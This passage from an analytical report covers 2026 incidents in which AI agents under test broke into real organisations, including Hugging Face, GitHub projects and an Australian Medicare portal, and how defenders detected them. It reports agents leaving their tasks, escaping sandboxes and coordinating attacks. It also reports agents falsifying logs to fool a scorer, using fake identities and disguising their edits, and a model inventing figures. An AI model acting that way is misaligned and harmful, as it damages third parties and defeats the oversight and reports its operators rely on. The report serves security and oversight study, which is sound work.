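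OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. The repair removed the agents' shared login and restricted what they could ask the server to do. But the agents could still reach a common server, and within two days of its return to service they had found new ways to use it to exchange messages and access the internet.

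Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as a failure to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which it published the same day, says they "should" have.

### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

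Hugging Face detected the agents by correlating several signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its monitoring system uses a language model to separate signs of an attack from the daily noise in security telemetry. The disclosure is good evidence that correlation can catch an agent-run attack, although it is one company's account of its own system.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on Thursday 16 July, saying that it had detected it "earlier this week" but not giving the time of the first alert. If that means Monday, the agents had been inside for nearly two days. Hugging Face also announced that it would now page a responder within minutes of a severe signal on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend response had been slower. Two days is shorter than Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days, but the agents gained administrator-level access in less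 than one day.

METR found that on 10 July, before the break-in, Hugging Face rejected some of the agents' requests as automated traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. Many programs use the site every day, so Hugging Face would have had little reason to investigate the rejections. The agents may not have stood out once inside, either. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, thought the agent behaved somewhat cautiously and was not trying to break things (Fortune, 2026).

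Hugging Face's response doesn't explain most of the fall in the agents' activity. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, but it doesn't know which. Cutting off access still mattered because the remaining agents did serious damage. They joined Hugging Face's private network that evening and copied source code early on 13 July.

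Hugging Face then used language models to work out what the agents had done. From more than 17,000 recorded events, the models reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Dubach's reconstruction on his personal site, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, gives the full count as 17,613 actions. The earliest dates from 9 July, two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, so some of the actions gave the company no chance to notice the agents.

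Hugging Face had first sent the logs to commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an openly published model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials from leaving Hugging Face. An earlier Fortune article (2026) says that the Chinese model helped detect the attack, but Hugging Face mentions the model only when describing the later analysis.

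METR's investigators had the same trouble inside OpenAI's offices. Cyber classifiers interfered with their use of GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI gave them access without the classifiers. METR called this access crucial. A company under attack on a weekend may not have time to arrange such an exception. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident, but says this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

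### The alert on 19 July

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer trying to find out whether its own data was affected.

An alert about a separate attack, on OpenAI itself, eventually led the company to its agents. On 19 July agents were breaking into OpenAI's research systems again, some of them using a different internal model. They found a signing key and tools that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. RAND had seen one model build on another's progress in the same way.

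| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool reports unusual use of identities linked to the package server |
| 14:43 | Agents steal access tokens and use them to read 956 stored secrets, some of them for the monitoring tool's own sensors |
| 15:59 | Agents break out of the server's container and control the machine beneath it |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
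| 17:34 | An agent solves an assigned ExploitGym task |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

The first attempt to stop the runs came five and a half hours after the alert, and the agents made most of that day's recorded progress during those hours. OpenAI has since required responders to its most severe alerts about model behaviour to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had covered this alert and someone had seen the alert immediately, the runs would have stopped about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

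On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted the company. During its own response, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found both the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package server. Each company held part of the evidence, and the two companies compared it in less than a day once OpenAI knew what to ask.

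OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice the intrusion if the agents had not attacked its own systems again. Its alert came more than eight days after the agents first obtained login details from a Hugging Face server. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. By then Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

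Stopping the models completely took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version that was handling a little traffic.

### How many agents took part

OpenAI invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour, and they worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

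Most agents that knew about the attack took part. Of 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% joined. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused for that reason. Others set their doubts aside when another agent gave them permission, although no agent had the authority to give it.

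These figures are estimates, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 of them, and the model made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The total for the message board is probably more reliable than the classifications of motive, because the investigators traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. They believe the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, but many transcripts have gaps, so the transcripts record only a little over 90% of what agents did on the board.

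### Hard tasks and long runs

Agents were most likely to leave their assigned work when they could not do it. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one of the other 700 ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700)).

Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. This may be partly because a longer run gives an agent more chances to find it. OpenAI found that some agents turned to riskier methods as they continued, and that they rarely gave up. It did not publish an experiment that varied the difficulty and length of the work separately, so we can't tell from its figures how much each contributed.

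Training had probably strengthened this behaviour. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the test system, copied the original and received a high reward. OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning from one of the research model's training runs and found that attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common as training went on. Regular monitoring might have revealed this before the July evaluations.

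The same pattern could help a team that can watch only some runs closely. OpenAI already knew which tasks no model had solved, so watching long runs of those tasks would probably have covered most of the agents that later used the board.

### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI says the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Most already had a way to calculate the correct answer, but they believed the scorer would reject it unless they had used the assigned flaw. In METR's sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% seemed to mainly want information about the scorer, and about 30% wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. A model classified the agents, and the investigators did not check its classifications in detail.

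The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained an answer, so they could have passed by submitting the one they had calculated. The missing check may also explain why OpenAI's models had failed on only 22% of the tasks, when METR cites the benchmark's creators as estimating that 30 to 40% are impossible. Some of the tasks the models solved may be impossible to solve in the intended way.

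A more important disagreement is about the logs. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to falsify records of the agents' actions affected what its graders or monitors see. METR found that at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI supplied, about 7%, showed a different command from the one the agent had run. METR saw only small tests of this method, which were easy to spot, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record, but neither organisation has explained the difference. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside the investigation's scope.

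The companies' timelines also disagree about the application on Modal. Hugging Face says the agents ran their first command there with full control at 04:01 on 9 July, according to Dubach, while OpenAI first confirms that level of control at 11:34. The gap of seven and a half hours shows how hard it is to reconstruct an agent's actions exactly, even with the provider's logs, but it doesn't change who noticed the intrusion first.

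OpenAI also changed its description of the main model. In July it called the model "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but in August it said it had never intended to release the model. OpenAI has said that Astra, its next public model, was not involved, but acknowledged that the other internal model used on 19 July came from the same family as Astra and had different later training.

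### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have caught the agents?

OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. It tested this afterward, on activity it already knew to be dangerous, and describes some of the results as preliminary. METR's investigation did not cover how well the safeguards work, so nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of this claim.

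The cyber classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym, but they would also have flagged an agent that followed every rule, because the work consists of writing exploits. OpenAI had turned them off because they would have blocked much of the test. METR thought they would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack as well. Hugging Face had the same problem with safeguards that recognised attack commands but could not detect that a defender had sent them.

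OpenAI's auto-review system suits the problem better. A second model reviews actions that need extra permission before the agent can take them. OpenAI found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it tested. OpenAI did not publish the number of runs or the false alarm rate, so outsiders can't judge whether the system would be practical across tens of thousands of agents.

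OpenAI also repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and harness from its products, and found that agents became more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the task. If the number of attackers had fallen by a factor of 100, about 7 would have joined instead of 700, which would have made the large-scale cooperation much less likely. But a small number could still have caused a breach, because one agent found the Hugging Face tokens and was the first to make a server reveal its login details.

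OpenAI's strongest claim is that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. At the time, OpenAI used such monitors elsewhere but had not applied them to these evaluations. The claimed timing is plausible, because by the end of 9 July agents had escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and taken over the application on Modal. They also described their actions openly. One wrote, "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope."

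However, OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour, and detectors usually do better on cases their developers have studied than on new ones. METR's work also gives a reason for caution. An attacking agent had proposed a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and one of METR's analysis agents reviewed the case without making clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

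False alarms would also take up staff time. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 runs and each alert took half an hour to check, staff would spend 100 hours on them. A fair test of the monitor would use runs its developers had not seen, include many harmless ones, and measure how quickly staff stopped the dangerous ones.

Even a timely page might not have stopped the attack. On 27 June, staff received a correct alert, found its cause and let the evaluation continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, not just find its cause. If OpenAI had rated the port sweep as severe, the rule would have stopped that run two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face.

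## Other agents under test that attacked real systems, and how this came to light

Hugging Face noticed the intruders in its systems within about two days. Several other organisations that agents under test broke into during 2026 learned of the intrusion only when an AI developer told them. In most cases the developer had also missed the intrusion at the time and found it later by searching old records of its tests.

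### The Tor alert at the UK's AI Security Institute

In late July 2026, AISI carried out 122 runs with seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had open internet access to download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

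AISI then searched all 122 runs and found that agents in 10 of them had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, starting on 25 July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, so these figures are a poor basis for comparing the models. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

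The most serious case was an attempted supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. The agent researched a software project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its code, but the maintainer refused. When the change was challenged in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Agents also sent harmful files to people directly. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

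The agent was still running when it responded to the public challenge, so someone outside AISI had become suspicious before AISI ended the runs. AISI's alert came after the fact from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself. The alert also depended on the agent using Tor, which it did to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. By then, agents had been acting outside their task for up to three days without triggering an alert.

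The difficulty of the task probably contributed, as in the Hugging Face case. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions during a test and checking past evaluations for similar behaviour.

### Four Claude cases in old transcripts

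OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 runs and began on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and by the next day it had found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April.

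All three happened in exercises run with Irregular, the testing company. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access and had to retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a misconfiguration gave it internet access.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used login details from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

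PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour, which limited the number of victims. Anthropic, however, learned of the attack only from its own transcripts. It notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not detected anything. Anthropic did not say whether the security company was one of the two.

Anthropic's first search also missed a January intrusion by an early version of Opus 4.6. According to SecurityWeek, the AI agents searching for relevant transcripts overlooked the batch containing it, which staff came across in August while collecting material for METR. OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports that the model gained administrator access to another organisation's system, changed settings and read personal information.

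Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four cases and no others that were as serious. This makes it much less likely that its records contain another large intrusion, although the search still relied on Claude's judgement.

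Anthropic's tests of its monitors show how that judgement can fail. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify its actions as harming nobody. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in these cases.

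In July, Anthropic had similarly explained the attacks by saying that Claude believed it was in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. A monitor therefore has to compare a model's explanation with its actions. METR is independently investigating all four cases.

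### Gemini and Meta

Irregular told all the affected AI companies about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). One was Google, whose Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Gemini guessed a password at a company with the same name as its fictional target. Gemini entered the other two with login details it had found in public code repositories. It reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

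Google confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. Google said it had not needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended and Gemini had stopped itself each time. But Gemini stopped only after it had got in, and the weak password and exposed login details would have worked for other intruders too. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said Google had ensured the companies "were made aware". Her statement does not show whether any of them had already noticed the intrusions.

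Meta has also disclosed a case linked to Irregular's tests. According to ETV Bharat, Meta said its model did not escape a secure test environment or carry out an advanced attack. An agent can do serious damage without either, as in the Claude cases, where the models used an open connection and basic techniques.

Several of these discoveries may therefore go back to a single detection. Hugging Face discovered its intruders, and OpenAI then made its disclosure, which led Anthropic to search its records and contact Irregular. Without Hugging Face's discovery, the intrusions from January to May might have remained unknown for much longer.

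### The Australian Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June while researching medical spending for an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from documents released in parliament in November. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

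The agent got the portal's server to carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

| Stage, in Australian time | Length |
|---|---|
| From the break-in on 19 June until OpenAI had recorded it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
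| From OpenAI's record to its email on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the first time anyone at the agency read it | 35 and a half hours |
| From then until the agency took the portal offline on 15 September | Just over 4 days |

OpenAI found the intrusion during a review of billions of training and test runs. It said it waited to send the email because it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent the email to a public mailbox for reports of security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, initially rated the incident as low impact. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

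Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said an investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agent took little and probably left far fewer records than the agents at Hugging Face, so the agency might still have noticed a longer intrusion. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reported in September that the agent might also have affected three other public bodies, but nobody had confirmed this.

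### Forty agents at Epoch AI

Some agents are easy to notice, as a case from October shows. To see what agents would do with an impossible task, the research company Trajectory Labs asked them for the official answers to non-existent problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark owned by Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* relays both organisations' accounts of what followed.

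On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' login details and internal records. Epoch AI noticed and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours it recorded 487 messages and 36,411 requests to a test address it had prepared. The requests averaged about 200 a minute, compared with an average of three actions a minute at Hugging Face.

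When researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the website, some agents noticed the substitution, found the real server's address and returned to it. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this independently.

### How long discovery took

The next table lists the cases in the order they began, all in 2026. For Gemini and Meta, it uses the date when Irregular told the companies about the problem, though they may have found the intrusions earlier or later.

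| Agent and target | First action | Discovery | Delay | What revealed it | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6, one organisation | January | August | About 7 months | Transcripts collected for METR | A later review |
| Three Claude models, three organisations | April (earliest) | 23–24 July | About 3 months for the earliest | Search of 141,006 runs | A later review |
| Gemini, three companies | May | Late July | 2–3 months | Notice from Irregular | The testing company |
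| Meta's model | – | Late July | – | Notice from Irregular | The testing company |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days | Review of billions of runs | A later review |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11 July | About 13 July | About 2 days | Several signals combined | The victim |
| Agents at AISI, people and projects on GitHub | 25 July | 28 July | About 3 days | Tor traffic | The operator, after an outsider had become suspicious |
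| Trajectory Labs' agents, Epoch AI | 20 October | While the agents were active | Unclear, probably short | Suspicious activity on the website | The victim |

The three cases detected from live activity came to light within days, while those found by searching old transcripts took weeks or months. The evidence was already available during these longer delays. Anthropic had transcripts of the January intrusion for about seven months before anyone recognised it.

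The table can't show whether detection improved during the year. Recent cases seem to have been found faster because the ones that take longer to find haven't come to light yet, and the Zero Day Clock's exploitation times have the same problem. An October intrusion that took as long to find as the January one would come to light only in May 2027.

### Cases that remain unknown

The table includes only intrusions that someone found and disclosed, and developers do not disclose everything they find. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring. OpenAI knew about the takeover but did not disclose it, and later explained that it had not considered the takeover a security incident. The company also acknowledged an intrusion involving the software service RubyGems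 only after outsiders reported it.

In September, OpenAI published six further reports of unwanted behaviour. In one, a model answering a routine question about earnings in a Californian county found someone's exposed access key and used it without permission. It still could not get the figures, so it invented them. OpenAI described its earlier disclosures as ad hoc and introduced rules for future ones, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). In CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia welcomed the rules but pointed out that the process is still internal and voluntary.

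The known victims are not typical either. Anthropic's research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, so organisations with better security mostly don't appear in the table. Victims with weak passwords may also have weak monitoring, so an average company might notice an attack more often than these victims did. But some victims may have detected an attack without recognising that an AI agent was behind it.

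Most of the agents ran without the safeguards that developers add to public models. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the three Claude cases it studied in detail. The cases are therefore weak evidence about how ordinary customers' agents behave, but more relevant to attackers who run open models without such safeguards.

Few of the agents had much reason to hide, and nobody had told them to avoid detection. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence. The agent at AISI did disguise its work, but mainly to win over the project's maintainers. An agent instructed to stay hidden might take much longer to detect.

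The cases also can't show how often agents attack outside their task. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, while the first three Claude cases involved six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. Much of that difference may come from how the tests were set up, since AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access for a difficult attack exercise. Simulations can compare models under the same conditions without endangering real people. In one AISI simulation, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

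## What human analysts can do with the alerts they get

Several of the intrusions described so far set off alerts that nobody acted on in time. Analysts have good reason to doubt an alert, because when attacks are rare, most alerts are false even if the detector is very accurate.

### Why most alerts are false

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) considers a small network that produces a million log records a day. It assumes two attempted intrusions a day that affect ten records each, so 20 records are hostile. A detector that flags 99% of the hostile records and 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise about 20 true alerts and 1,000 false ones a day, so about 2% of its alerts would be real.

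If a share *h* of records is hostile, and the detector flags a share *d* of the hostile records and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the share of alerts that are correct is *hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*). People commit the base-rate fallacy when they ignore *h* and assume that an alert from a 99% accurate detector is 99% likely to be correct.

The table shows how the result changes with the detector and the number of attacks.

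| Change | True alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| The detector catches every hostile record | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| False alarms fall from 0.1% to 0.001% | 20 | 10 | 66% |
| Two independent detectors must agree | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| Two detectors must agree but share a tenth of their false alarms | 20 | 100 | 16% |
| 4,400 hostile records a day | 4,356 | 996 | 81% |

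With alerts, as with suspected vulnerabilities, rejecting false alarms matters far more than catching more real cases. Requiring two detectors to agree helps much less when the same harmless cause can trigger both.

The last row uses the average daily pace of the agents at Hugging Face. Axelsson doubted that hostile activity would ever grow fast enough to change the odds that an alert is real, but a single busy agent could change them on the network it attacks. The 81% figure depends on the detector recognising almost every action. If it recognised 1% of them, there would be 44 true alerts, and 4% of all alerts would be real. But those 44 would probably concern a few machines, so software that groups alerts by machine could make the intrusion stand out.

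### How many alerts a team gets

Estimates of how many alerts security teams usually get differ widely. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security teams, puts the median organisation at about 100 alerts a day and the largest at close to 1,000, but notes that no standard benchmark exists. A survey by the security vendor Vectra AI found an average of 3,832, according to Urgent Communications' *Security Operations Center (SOC) teams*.

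In the peer-reviewed paper *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre with nine security staff. Between December 2020 and July 2022 the centre's monitoring raised about 25,000 alerts a day. Software handled 45% of them automatically, which left nearly 14,000 a day for people.

If all nine worked an eight-hour day and did nothing else, each would have 19 seconds per alert. In Banstola, Irving and colleagues' *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), analysts at a university estimated that investigating a routine alert takes 8 to 20 minutes. At 15 minutes each, the nine could investigate 288 alerts a day, or 2% of the total. They would have to close the rest in groups or leave them unread.

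Only 0.01% of the centre's alerts came from successful attacks. Failed attempts caused 27% and legitimate activity caused 49%, while the researchers could not explain the remaining 24%. Of the 11 successful attacks during the four years of alert data, analysts could not have detected 4 even by reading every network alert.

### Nights, weekends and fatigue

In one of those 11 attacks, an intruder got into a server at the supercomputing centre at 03:42 one night in November 2021, through a database account that had no password. The first alert came two minutes later, when the server began scanning outside machines. By the time an analyst cut the server off at 07:11, it had set off 1,100 alerts, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine there over four hours.

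The alerts were therefore easy to tell apart from the usual noise, and a rule that counted alerts per machine could have woken someone before 04:00. This intrusion probably also accounts for nearly all of the 1,114 alerts behind the 0.01% figure, so counting individual alerts makes the attacks look more scattered than they were.

The same pattern appears in the centre's records of 227 successful attacks over two decades. Where the times are known, attacks began fairly evenly across the week, but staff discovered the most on Mondays and the fewest on Sundays. Discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning, although more attacks began outside working hours than during them. The team works around the clock, but with fewer people at night. A week has 168 hours, so keeping even one analyst on duty takes more than four full-time staff, not counting cover for leave.

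Understaffing can cause the same delay at any hour. In March 2023 an employee of the British outsourcing company Capita unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. A high-priority alert followed within 10 minutes, but Capita took 58 hours to quarantine the device, according to the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, in *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025). The attacker gained control of an administrator account within four hours and later stole about a terabyte of data, according to the legal blog Alston Privacy.

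Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour. Its security team was understaffed and had fallen well short of that target for at least six months, as Trethowans' *Lessons from the ICO’s Capita enforcement action* explains. Responding to this alert within an hour might have stopped the attacker before they compromised the administrator account.

There is less direct evidence on fatigue. Axelsson found no experiments with security analysts and relied on studies of factories and power stations, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. More recent research consists mostly of interviews and surveys. According to Yang and colleagues, these record people's perceptions but don't measure the effect of too many alerts.

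Even a well-rested analyst can miss an attack when most alerts are false. If 2% of alerts are real, an analyst who closes every alert unread is right 98% of the time. More sleep or training would not change that percentage, but a detector with fewer false alarms would lower it.

### Reading an alert and judging it

An alert can correctly report an event that isn't part of an attack. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found in *99% False Positives* (2022) that security staff attribute most of their false positives to "benign triggers", real events with a legitimate explanation. The furniture company's backup tool did start a command program eleven times, as the rule reported. To judge the twelfth alert, the analyst needed to know whether the backup tool had caused that one too.

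The explanation for an alert is often not in any log. At the university that Banstola and colleagues studied, one rule flagged connections to a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Intruders use such services, but so do students experimenting with their own devices. Analysts who knew that students did this closed 15 of these alerts as benign after an AI assistant had labeled them uncertain.

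Security teams can mistake their own tests for attacks. At the supercomputing centre, the most persistent apparent attacker was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the automatic blocking and had never documented. It made attempts on 573 different days.

AI agents make this judgement harder because companies increasingly use them for ordinary work. A legitimate agent may log in at night, read hundreds of files and retry a failed command, much as an attacker's agent would. For example, at 03:00 one account at the furniture company might read settings files, try a password on the file server and then query the customer database.

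| Possible explanation | What would support it | How it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised test | A contract that names these systems and dates, and a tester who confirms the activity | A real intruder is active during the test, or the tester has gone beyond the agreed systems |
| The company's own agent | A record of the agent's account and task, and an operator who confirms the run | Someone has hijacked the agent, or it has gone beyond its task |
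| Attack | Nobody responsible recognises the activity | A colleague forgot to document a test, or the agent's operator is asleep |

OpenAI's staff correctly traced the port sweep of 27 June to their own evaluation and let it continue. But besides identifying an agent's owner, an analyst has to check whether the owner allowed what the agent is doing. In the middle of the night, that is possible only if someone has already written down what the owner allows.

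Adding legitimate agents also lowers the share of alerts that are real. Suppose a company runs 50 agents and each sets off a false alert every ten days, for a total of about 1,800 a year. If one hostile agent a year sets off a single alert, about 1 in 1,800 alerts is real. With 500 legitimate agents, about 1 in 18,000 is real, even though the detector is just as accurate.

### What AI triage does

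Triage means deciding which alerts deserve a full investigation. AI systems can now do much of the work that this decision requires. In the last four months of their 14-month study, Banstola and colleagues gave experienced analysts an AI assistant built around an openly published model. Given a suspicious outside address, the assistant checks the address's reputation, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, identifies the machine's owner and drafts a report. It can read records but can't change anything, and a person decides how to close the alert.

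Analysts used at least part of the assistant's text in 98 of 108 reports (91%) but kept its verdict in only 72 (67%). Most of the disagreements were over the 40 alerts it had labeled uncertain, 26 of which analysts closed as benign. They also deleted its expressions of doubt from 26 reports. Their local knowledge may have justified these changes, but a colleague who reads the report later can't see that the evidence was weak.

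The assistant made few obvious errors, but it once named a suspicious internet address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. This error was hard to spot because the invented address fitted the pattern described in the alert, and the analyst discovered it only by asking where the address had come from. In another case, the assistant reported malware on a computer because the alert had mentioned that malware as background.

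Analysts ran only three alerts through the assistant in more than four weeks at first. Use rose after the developers made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and in the last four weeks analysts ran 48% of all alerts through it. Because the language model could not create these images, analysts could use them to check a claim without repeating the search.

The study estimates that the assistant saved its three main users 30 to 50% of their time. The estimate is uncertain because nobody had timed the analysts without the assistant. Two of them took a median of 7.6 and 9.9 minutes per alert, less than or about the same as they estimated for manual work. The third took 20.6 minutes, after estimating 8 for a routine alert. The study also can't show how often the final verdicts were right, because the analysts had seen the assistant's answer and no independent expert rechecked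 the cases.

In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI investigator tested on cases with known answers recognised 461 of 475 real attacks (97%) and dismissed 234 of 319 false alerts (73%). *SIR-Bench* reports that human analysts under time pressure typically recognise 85 to 90% of attacks and dismiss 70 to 80% of false alerts, but those figures come from general operational data, not from these cases.

Real attacks made up 60% of that test, far more than in a normal queue. If the same system screened the 20 true and 1,000 false alerts in Axelsson's example, it would pass on about 19 true and 266 false ones. At 15 minutes per alert, the analysts' work would fall from 255 hours to 71, but only about 7% of the remaining alerts would be real.

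### How far analysts rely on the verdict

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested how an AI verdict changes people's decisions. In the trial, 167 professional analysts each received 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdict and reasoning, with the emails it considered malicious placed first. A third got the emails in the same order but didn't know AI was involved.

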